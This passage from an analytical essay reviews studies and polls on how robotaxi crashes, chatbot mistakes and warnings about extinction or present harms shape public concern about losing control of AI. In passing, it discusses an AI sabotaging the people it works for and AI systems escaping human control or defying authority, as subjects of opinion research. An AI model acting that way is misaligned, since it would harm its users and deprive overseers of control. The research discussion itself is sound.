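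Ezal's sabotage resembles a control problem more than a benefits error does, because the AI pursues its own aim at the expense of the people it works for. Participants rated how likely an AI was to "do something illegal even if an authority figure told them not to", which is close to a question about control. But Manoli and colleagues averaged this item with five others on topics such as cheating and disloyalty, and someone can think AIs are dishonest without thinking they could escape human control.

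They also compared deliberate harm with no harm, but not with accidental harm. If an assistant that ruined its coworkers' day by mistake would have damaged the reputation of all AIs just as much, then the intent to harm made no difference. Testing accidental harm too would help to separate a general dislike of harmful machines from concern about what those machines are trying to do.

### Silly mistakes and hard successes

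People also judge a machine by which tasks it gets wrong. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) argues that people expect whatever is hard for humans to be hard for AI, a habit the paper calls human projection.

The habit makes sense when we judge other people. Suppose strong students answer 99% of easy maths questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while weak students answer 80% and 20% correctly. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees the student get one question wrong. If the question was easy, a weak student was 20 times as likely as a strong one to miss it (20% against 1%), so the teacher can be about 95% sure that the student is weak. If it was hard, a weak student was only twice as likely to miss it (80% against 40%), so the teacher can be only 67% sure. For the same reason, a correct answer to a hard question is better evidence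 of strength than a correct answer to an easy one.

This reasoning fails when the tasks that are hard for a machine differ from those that are hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux model how hard people think a task is for an AI as λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A, where δ_H is how hard the task is for humans, δ_A is how hard it actually is for the AI, and λ is how much people project human difficulty onto the AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

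Researchers gave 414 school maths questions to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. It answered 82% of them correctly, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found the questions. But 911 people who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and a 65% chance on the hardest.

Participants then saw ChatGPT answer one question and revised their prediction for another. The estimates imply that their confidence fell by about 5 percentage points more after a mistake on one of the easiest questions than after a mistake on one of the hardest. It rose by about 13 points more after a success on one of the hardest questions than after a success on one of the easiest. People therefore seemed to learn more from successes on hard questions than from mistakes on easy ones. This may be partly because the question they were predicting was always hard,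 and so more similar to the hard questions they had seen ChatGPT answer.

The second test used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to an answer people have already checked. When it picks the wrong match, it gives good advice about something else. When asked which car seat to buy, it once explained where in the car to install one, and another time it recommended baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

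Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like these, in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless but one as a much more understandable mistake. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy dropped 80% more after the stranger mistakes than after the more understandable ones, and their trust dropped 75% more. When offered a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the stranger mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used Dewey, but that is only about 6 people against 15, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

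Presenting an AI as human-like may encourage projection. In another experiment, 117 people assigned maths problems to either a human or an AI that was worse than humans at easy problems and better at hard ones. After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of those shown the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, wanted to use it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those shown it as a "black box". Voice assistants have names and speak aloud, so their owners may be especially likely to judge them as they would a person.

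Not every experiment supports the idea. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five mistakes in ten attempts. Participants then bid to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. More mistakes lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 and then 21. But people who had seen it fail at simple diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen it fail at complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

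Failures at simple diagrams reduced people's general expectations of AI slightly more. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five such failures. If that result holds up, these mistakes most affect the people a public campaign would most like to reach.

There may also be limits to how widely people generalise from a device's abilities. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people generalising from a model's right and wrong answers across 79 tasks, and found that they did so in consistent, predictable ways. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people in that study generalised from maths to physics but not to literature. People who see a self-driving car fail may therefore infer little about an AI that writes software or runs a company.

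### Distrust without fear of lost control

Fear of losing control of AI depends on believing both that the system might have a harmful aim and that it would be capable enough to stop people from correcting it. A silly mistake can strengthen one of these beliefs and weaken the other.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will have a harmful aim and a 50% chance that, if it does, people will be unable to stop it. The listener's estimate of the chance of losing control is then 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%. Now the listener hears about a voice assistant that was asked to dim the lights and ordered a lamp instead. The story makes AI seem less trustworthy, so the listener raises the first figure to 25%, but it also makes AI seem rather stupid, so the listener lowers the second to 30%. The new estimate is 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%. A survey about trust in AI would make the story look like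 a successful warning, although the listener now thinks losing control is less likely.

Success at a hard task could have the opposite effect. If the same listener hears that an AI has solved a problem that defeated experts, they might lower the first figure to 15% because the system seems to work well, and raise the second to 80%. Their estimate of the chance of losing control would then rise to 12%, even though they trust AI more.

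These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured both beliefs before and after a device example. In the real experiments, the people who read about Tammy Dobbs expected more miscalculations, and the parents expected more useless answers. Both groups became more worried about reliability, as redirection predicts. Neither experiment tested whether participants understood how a competent system could cause harm by pursuing the wrong goal.

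There is less direct evidence on voice assistants. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *"Like Having a Really Bad PA"*, interviewed 14 people who used assistants such as Siri and found that their expectations differed greatly from what the software could do. Playful features, such as jokes, had made it seem cleverer than it was. After disappointments, people tended to keep to simple tasks. This fits the idea that failures lower people's estimates of ability, but the study had no comparison group, and the interviews were about using a product, not the future of AI.

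### Crashes and fear of self-driving cars

Real accidents reach many more people than experiments do. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. AAA, the American motoring association, reported in *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicles Slips* (2018) that 73% of drivers in April 2018 would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in late 2017.

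Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, which gives that difference a standard error of about two points, so a ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The Uber death may not have been the only cause, because a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in California five days later. Fear also remained below the 78% that AAA recorded in early 2017. The crashes may have reversed much of a recent decline in fear without raising it to a new high.

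The Cruise crash of October 2023 did not visibly raise drivers' fear of self-driving vehicles in AAA's surveys. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. AAA found that 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. The surveys were a year apart, so fear could have risen in October and faded by January. The bigger change, from 55% to 68%, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, before the crash.

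The Cruise crash would illustrate a badly chosen goal better than most accidents, because pulling over after a collision is normally the safe thing to do. But the car had also misjudged what kind of collision it was in, so a listener could just as reasonably see a reliability problem. AAA asked only whether people would be afraid to ride, so the answers can't show which interpretation people hold.

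Experiments on blame give mixed results. Manoli and colleagues describe one by Hong in which 248 people read about fictional accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially if the victim died. But Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people found harm to a pedestrian more acceptable when an automated vehicle caused it than when a human driver did.

People may also reject self-driving cars that are already safer than the average driver. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reported three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, who wanted such cars to meet extremely high safety standards before they would use them. One reason was a general reluctance to rely on algorithms. Another was that most people think they drive more safely than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving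 themselves. Both attitudes were hard to change. Someone may therefore object to a robotaxi out of pride in their own driving, for reasons unrelated to advanced AI.

None of these studies measured a spillover from cars to advanced AI, and the timing of other surveys offers only hints. Americans ranked harm from AI low in Zhang and Dafoe's survey in June 2018, less than three months after Herzberg's death. Concern about AI in Pew's polls was also no higher in June 2026 than in the summer before the Cruise crash. A large and lasting spillover therefore looks unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. Comparing two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only a change of about six points or more, and other developments in AI during those years could also have affected opinion.

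### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo had problems on freeways in a year when it could also point to a strong safety record. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of its cars entered closed lanes on Route 101 on November 5. On Interstate 280, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Paoletto reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and called them an imminent hazard to public safety.

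Waymo stopped using freeways in all five of the operating areas where it had been driving on them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time that year that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

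Less than two months earlier, Waymo had announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 crashes over some 271 million miles, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles (1.28 versus 4.06 crashes per million miles), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

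Both sets of facts can be true, because a car that rarely hurts anyone may still be bad at recognising roadworks, but they could leave people with very different impressions. Most human drivers can see that a lane is closed, so projection predicts that people will treat the incursions as silly mistakes and conclude that the cars are not very capable. The crash figures describe something people find harder, driving for years without an accident, but many drivers believe they already do this. By Waymo's own figure, a driver would need a risk of an injury crash below 18% of the average to be safer than its cars, and few people are likely to make that calculation before deciding that they drive better.

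The film from Interstate 280 might have a different effect. The car probably tried to get past the police because it did not recognize what they were doing, but to a viewer it looks disobedient, and disobedience is closer to a control problem than a missed sign is. A speaker who presents the film as a machine defying authority may therefore raise concern about control, but with a misleading example that Waymo could easily rebut.

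AAA usually runs its yearly survey in January, so the first one after the freeway ban should come in early 2027. If AAA asks the same question, the results will show whether Americans have become more afraid to ride in a self-driving car, but not whether the ban changed what they think about advanced AI.

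## Experiments on warnings of catastrophe and of present harms

The studies of crashes and chatbot mistakes tested what people infer when a machine goes wrong. Other researchers have warned people directly, without mentioning devices, about a catastrophe or about present harms such as bias and lost jobs. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on crowding out, because they can show whether alarming people about one danger makes them less concerned about another.

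### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics often object that warnings about extinction distract people from the damage AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this objection with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

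Three of the four groups in each experiment read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks, one only about immediate risks and one only about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

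Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

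The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would probably have P-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. The adjusted P-values allow for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
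| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
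| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Reading five headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The effect was small (d between 0.2 and 0.25), assuming individual answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The headlines did not make people think AI was less capable of causing present harms, and may have made them think it was slightly more capable.

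Because both ratings rose, some of the effect may have been general alarm. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised the rating for present harms about two-thirds as much as they raised the rating for catastrophe. In the third, on the same scale, they raised it about half as much. Johnson and Tversky found a similar effect in 1983, when a story about one death raised people's estimates of deaths from unrelated causes. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants how important other social issues were, which could show whether the alarm extended beyond AI, but they do not discuss the answers in the article.

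One result does suggest that warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, with an adjusted P-value just above 0.05. In the third experiment, they rated it slightly higher than the control group did. If the two estimates were about equally precise, their average is a fall of 0.16 points with a margin of error of about 0.2, so the headlines may have slightly lowered these ratings or had no effect.

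Simple contrast could produce such a fall. Someone who has just read about human extinction may think a biased hiring decision matters less by comparison, without thinking it any less common. In the second experiment, the people who rated the impact of present harms lower also rated those harms as more likely. This fits the explanation, although the rise in likelihood could easily be due to chance.

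In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the public is much more concerned about present harms. But none of these questions asked people how worried they were. Bias and misinformation already exist, so anyone who answers accurately should rate them as more likely than extinction, however frightening they find extinction.

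People rated catastrophic risks and present harms about equally on impact. That is surprising if they were picturing the end of humanity, which would be far worse than more misinformation. Perhaps many rated present harms near the top of the ten-point scale, which left little room for anything worse, or perhaps they did not take the question about catastrophe literally. Either way, their answers don't reliably show how bad they think extinction would be.

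Hoes cautiously concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The results support that conclusion and agree with the experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which a packet of articles about catastrophe lowered readers' confidence in safety testing. Concern about safety testing applies to present systems too.

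### Whether present harms crowd out catastrophe

These results show how a warning about catastrophe affects concern about present harms. A speaker who opens with a familiar problem, such as biased hiring software or a robotaxi, needs to know whether doing so reduces concern about catastrophe, which these results don't show.

The two directions may differ because most people have some evidence, from the news or their own lives, that AI spreads misinformation or threatens jobs, and a headline about extinction gives them no reason to doubt it. They have much less evidence about catastrophe, so their idea of it may depend more on which AI they have just read about. This seemed to happen when people who had read about recommendation systems were less likely than people who had read about language models to agree that humans might lose control of AI.

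Contrast, on the other hand, should help the speaker. If bias looks less significant next to extinction, then extinction should look more significant next to bias, or at least no less so. The two effects could also occur together. A listener might decide that losing control of AI would be terrible but that most real AI problems involve unfair software.

Hoes and Gilardi collected the data needed to test this, because the people who read about present harms also rated the risk of catastrophe. A chart in the article shows that group's average ratings beside those of the other groups. But the text gives estimates only for the catastrophe headlines, so Hoes and Gilardi do not report how much the present-harm headlines changed concern about catastrophe or how uncertain that change was.

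The other results give a rough indication of the comparison's precision. On the ten-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.31 points with a P-value of 0.04, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. If the group that read about present harms was about the same size, the estimated effect on its ratings would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The third experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.42 points, but only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a change of 0.15.

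Severe crowding out would therefore probably be visible, but a reduction half as large as the increase the catastrophe headlines produced could easily go unnoticed. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can do a better analysis. Combining the first and third experiments, which both used the five-point capability scale, would narrow the margin of error.

In the article's factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, answers about existential risks and answers about immediate risks formed separate groups. People's answers reflected separate opinions about the two kinds of risk rather than one general opinion of AI, so a message could in principle change one of these opinions without changing the other.

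Even a clear result would not show whether self-driving cars and voice assistants help or mislead people about the risks of advanced AI. The article describes the immediate risks by the harm involved, such as biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and lost jobs, and does not mention either device. Hoes and Gilardi also did not compare headlines about a familiar product with headlines about the same harm without one. If one headline did mention a product, its effect would be combined with the effects of the other four.

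Obozintsev's 2018 thesis tested whether reading about unfair uses of emotion-recognition software changed students' worry that machines might threaten humanity. Their worry did not detectably change, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Messages about AI's present effects can change the policies people support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. AI's demand for energy has little to do with losing control of AI, but the issue evidently affected how much people wanted the government to restrain the technology. A campaign could therefore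 gain support for regulation by pointing to a present harm, without making anyone more afraid of advanced AI.

### A talk that argued for the danger directly

Headlines take a minute or two to read, but a campaigner may have much longer to explain the danger. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

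In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave the audience the same anonymous survey at the start and end of the event. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

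The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints to describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. The average rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The ranges were up to 20 points wide, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range.

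Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. That split is about 3,700 times more probable if each person had an 83% chance of moving up than if each was equally likely to move either way. The imbalance is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but this comparison doesn't establish its cause.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour of conversation about something else. People who had just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may also have felt they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. Forty people completed only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, including them would lower the average rise from six points to about four.

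The effect varied with how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed most, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain the danger to the public. They also became more confident in their estimates. But the group was small, and people reported their familiarity only after the talk, when those who had just learned a lot may have been more inclined to say they had known little. The drop among experts came from two people.

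The Harvard audience was also very unusual in how seriously it already took the danger. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. When AI researchers were asked a similar question about probability in 2023, their median answer was 5%. That question did not tell them to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded, but the wording probably does not explain the tenfold gap between their answer and the audience's.

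Within those limits, the survey suggests that a direct argument can raise people's estimates of the risk in about an hour. It cannot show whether Soares would have been more or less persuasive if he had started with a self-driving car, because no comparable audience heard that version.

### Writing oneself into a distant risk

Comparing advanced AI to a familiar device is supposed to make a remote danger feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to do this without an analogy, by having people write stories in which a danger affected their own lives. They studied a cut in American science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, neither of which involved advanced AI.

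The As-If Machine is a writing program built on a large language model. It first asks each participant about their circumstances. Separate parts of the program then write an opening for a story, predict how the event would affect the participant, and combine the two into a plot. In the science-funding study, the story began with the participant facing a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor because of cuts to training grants. The participant continued the story for six or seven minutes, and the program suggested a few words whenever they paused.

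Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these stories with two alternatives. One group read a story that experts had written on the same general subject. Another used the same program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The science-funding experiment had 1,007 participants and the satellite experiment had 894.

| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
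|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing about themselves made both dangers feel closer to participants, by almost the same amount. The writing had a medium-to-large effect on their attitudes to satellite security, including their spending priorities and their willingness to vote against politicians who cut its funding. It had at most a small effect on their attitudes to science funding.

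Subtracting one comparison from the other shows that people who read the experts' story felt 0.44 standard deviations closer to science funding, and 0.52 closer to a satellite attack, than people who wrote about something irrelevant. Their policy attitudes differed from that group's by only −0.06 and 0.13, both of which could easily be chance. A story about a robotaxi is more like the experts' story than like several minutes of personal writing, so it may make listeners feel closer to the subject without changing their views on policy.

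The comparison with the experts' story was not entirely fair for science funding. Participants given that story read about a new treatment that cured a girl's cancer, while those who used the As-If Machine wrote about their own delayed care. The stories therefore differed in whether the outcome was good or bad, as well as in who the main character was.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the satellite stories changed attitudes more because people had not formed firm opinions on the subject. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's attitudes to it. In both experiments, the stories also tended to affect people more if they knew less about the issue. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways, including the questions they asked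 about attitudes.

If the explanation is right, public opinion on advanced AI in late 2026 may be more like opinion on science funding. News about AI is now constant, most Americans say they are concerned about it, and Democrats were considerably more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. A personal story might have changed opinions more easily in 2018, when the public had heard much less about the danger.

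The stories mainly affected people who would otherwise have felt that the subject had nothing to do with them. In the satellite study, many participants said they had not realised how much they relied on satellites for card payments, phones and navigation. Familiar products helped here by showing what a person could lose in a satellite attack, such as the use of a bank card. An example like a robotaxi in a closed lane is meant instead to show how a machine could come to do something its makers did not want.

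A speaker talking about advanced AI could use familiar products as examples, such as by describing a day when people cannot trust any payment system or hospital computer. That might make the consequences feel real, but listeners would still need an explanation of why a capable system would cause them. They might think of criminals using good software before they think of a system pursuing its own aim.

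Some participants had trouble connecting their own story to the wider issue. When asked what had not worked, one participant in the science study said they had thought mostly about their own situation and less about how the country pays for research. About 13% of the substantive complaints in that study were of this kind. In the satellite study, 13 of 78 complaints were that the story described personal disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how policy could prevent it. Iyengar's work on episodic news, which focuses on individual cases, predicts that people would have the same difficulty with a story about one car.

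Others did not believe the story. More than a third of the complaints about the satellite scenario concerned plausibility, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A device example may have an advantage here, because even a listener who doubts that a robotaxi resembles advanced AI cannot dispute that it entered the closed lane. Despite some participants' disbelief, the satellite stories changed attitudes considerably on average.

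Participants gave all of these answers immediately after the writing task. They said what they would support and how they would vote, but the researchers did not check whether they followed through or whether the danger still felt close a month later.

### A few minutes against several months

The headline experiments fit the view that worries about AI usually complement each other. Someone who learns that AI could escape human control has no reason to stop believing that it can be biased, and may start to distrust the technology in general. If that is the normal pattern, a speaker can mention cars, jobs and extinction in the same talk without much fear that concern about one will reduce concern about another. Clearer Thinking's experiment suggests the same pattern, since people who worried more about one of its 16 AI dangers tended to worry more about the rest.

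But a survey that asks people to rate each risk separately cannot detect every way in which risks compete for attention. A participant can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor has only one front page, and a voter may raise only one subject with a candidate. Hoes and Gilardi asked some people to rank outcomes, which is closer to a forced choice, but the article concentrates on the separate ratings. The participants also read only one kind of headline, on one occasion, so they never had to decide which of two warnings deserved their attention.

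The experiments were short, which could bias the results in either direction. If the effects fade within days, a single reading would look more important than it is. But according to *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press before and after the launch*, a systematic review of longitudinal studies found that the effects of news frames can outlast the first exposure. If so, a tiny shift towards thinking of AI risk as a problem of faulty products might grow as people hear the same kind of story every week.

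The same article cites more than 500 published studies on agenda-setting, the tendency of the public to see a subject as more important when it gets more news coverage. Robotaxi stories could draw attention away from advanced AI without making anyone less worried about it, as with climate change during the pandemic, so surveys of individual worry might not show the shift.

Following the news for several months would not settle the matter either, because a single event can raise several concerns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises this problem with the claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then led more people to worry about extinction. Similarly, if coverage of robotaxis and concern about advanced AI both rose in a year of rapid progress, the progress could explain both.

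Competition may also occur within a single conversation. When a speaker gives five examples of AI going wrong, a sceptical listener can choose which one to answer and will probably pick the weakest. If that is a robotaxi in an empty construction zone, the sceptic can explain why better sensors would fix it and treat the whole argument as answered. Experiments in which people read one message with nobody arguing against it cannot detect this.

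A better test would randomly assign people to receive different news digests for several months. One group would regularly get stories about robotaxis and other familiar products, another would get stories about present harms such as bias, and a third would get no AI news. At the end, researchers would ask everyone to name the country's most important problems before asking about any specific risk.

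Such an experiment would need many participants, because so few people consider advanced AI a top issue. In The Argument's 2026 poll, about 2% of voters both thought extinction from AI was likely and named AI as a top issue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to complete the experiment.

Even that experiment would cover only individuals' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple form of the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present harms. But it notes that the results do not show how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

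## What campaigners have tested and what they advise

Several campaign groups have tested messages themselves rather than wait for a perfect experiment. Two research programmes recommend using concrete examples from people's lives, but with opposite aims. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, hopes that people who worry about jobs and children will press for laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on wording, wants people to think less about machines taking over and more about bias and justice. Both programmes mostly tested messages about present harms, not self-driving cars or voice assistants.

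### Picking the best and worst of four messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues argue that direct warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. All four want governments to reduce catastrophic risks, but they advise campaigners to begin with harms that people already recognise.

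A survey on October 20 and 21, 2025, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which were the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

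Researchers call this method best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. It forces people to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to nearly all of them. The simplest score for a message is (B − W) / N, where B is the number of times people chose it as best, W the number of times they chose it as worst, and N the number of times they saw it. If 100 people each see the same four messages once, N is 100 for each message.

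| Invented message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take your job | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| AI is harming children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| AI will help terrorists build weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| AI could end humanity | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

The scores add up to zero because every question produces one winner and one loser. In the real test, each person saw 60 messages (15 × 4). Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person and roughly 3,500 times in total, alongside different other messages each time.

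Messages about jobs had the highest average score of the six themes. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk in their abstract as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

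The test does not show that people reject every message about catastrophe, because weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk too. Trump voters and the oldest participants responded most to the weapons theme. People may find it easier to imagine a terrorist with a weapon than a machine that escapes human control, or, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, world events may have made them think more about security.

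With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also drag down a theme's score. This happened to mental health, where people strongly disliked a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real. That message accounted for the theme's low score, and the other two averaged zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its style, but three sentences about existential risk are a small sample of the ways to describe it.

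### What the ranking leaves out

Best-worst scaling compares messages only with one another, so the scores in the invented example would be the same whether all four messages persuaded everyone or none persuaded anyone. An average can also hide a committed minority. Ten of the 100 people chose the extinction message as best, and if those ten became activists, they might help a campaign more than 40 people who find a jobs message mildly compelling.

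More importantly, the test did not measure whether any message changed anyone's beliefs. Someone who chose a jobs message as the most compelling may have finished the survey no more worried about advanced AI than before, or may even have come to see AI as mainly an employment problem, which would be a form of crowding out.

People were also judging what would make them act, and they can be wrong about that. In Seismic's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought they were responsible for retraining or protecting their own position. The test was meant to find ways to get people to contact a legislator, and the highest-scoring theme may therefore do that poorly.

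Trippenbach and colleagues could have answered more of these questions by running a framing experiment with the same 1,063 participants. If they had split the participants between a jobs message, an extinction message and an unrelated text, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations on concern about loss of control.

Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests how messages affect support for Democrats, combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026 in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). Videos that attacked big companies and billionaires over AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. But the experiments measured support for a party, and the example the firm published was about losing a job, so the result is not evidence about fear of advanced AI.

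The same example shows that a persuasive message can misinform, since it told viewers that AI was "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, objects that the figure has no credible basis and that the firm was measuring how well a false claim wins votes. ITIF is selective too, presenting a nearly even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) as the public's real view. On another question in the same slides, 39% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and only 18% were optimistic.

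### Worry in five countries

Seismic's case for leading with jobs and children also draws on its June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presented the results as evidence that the public was "ready to mobilize".

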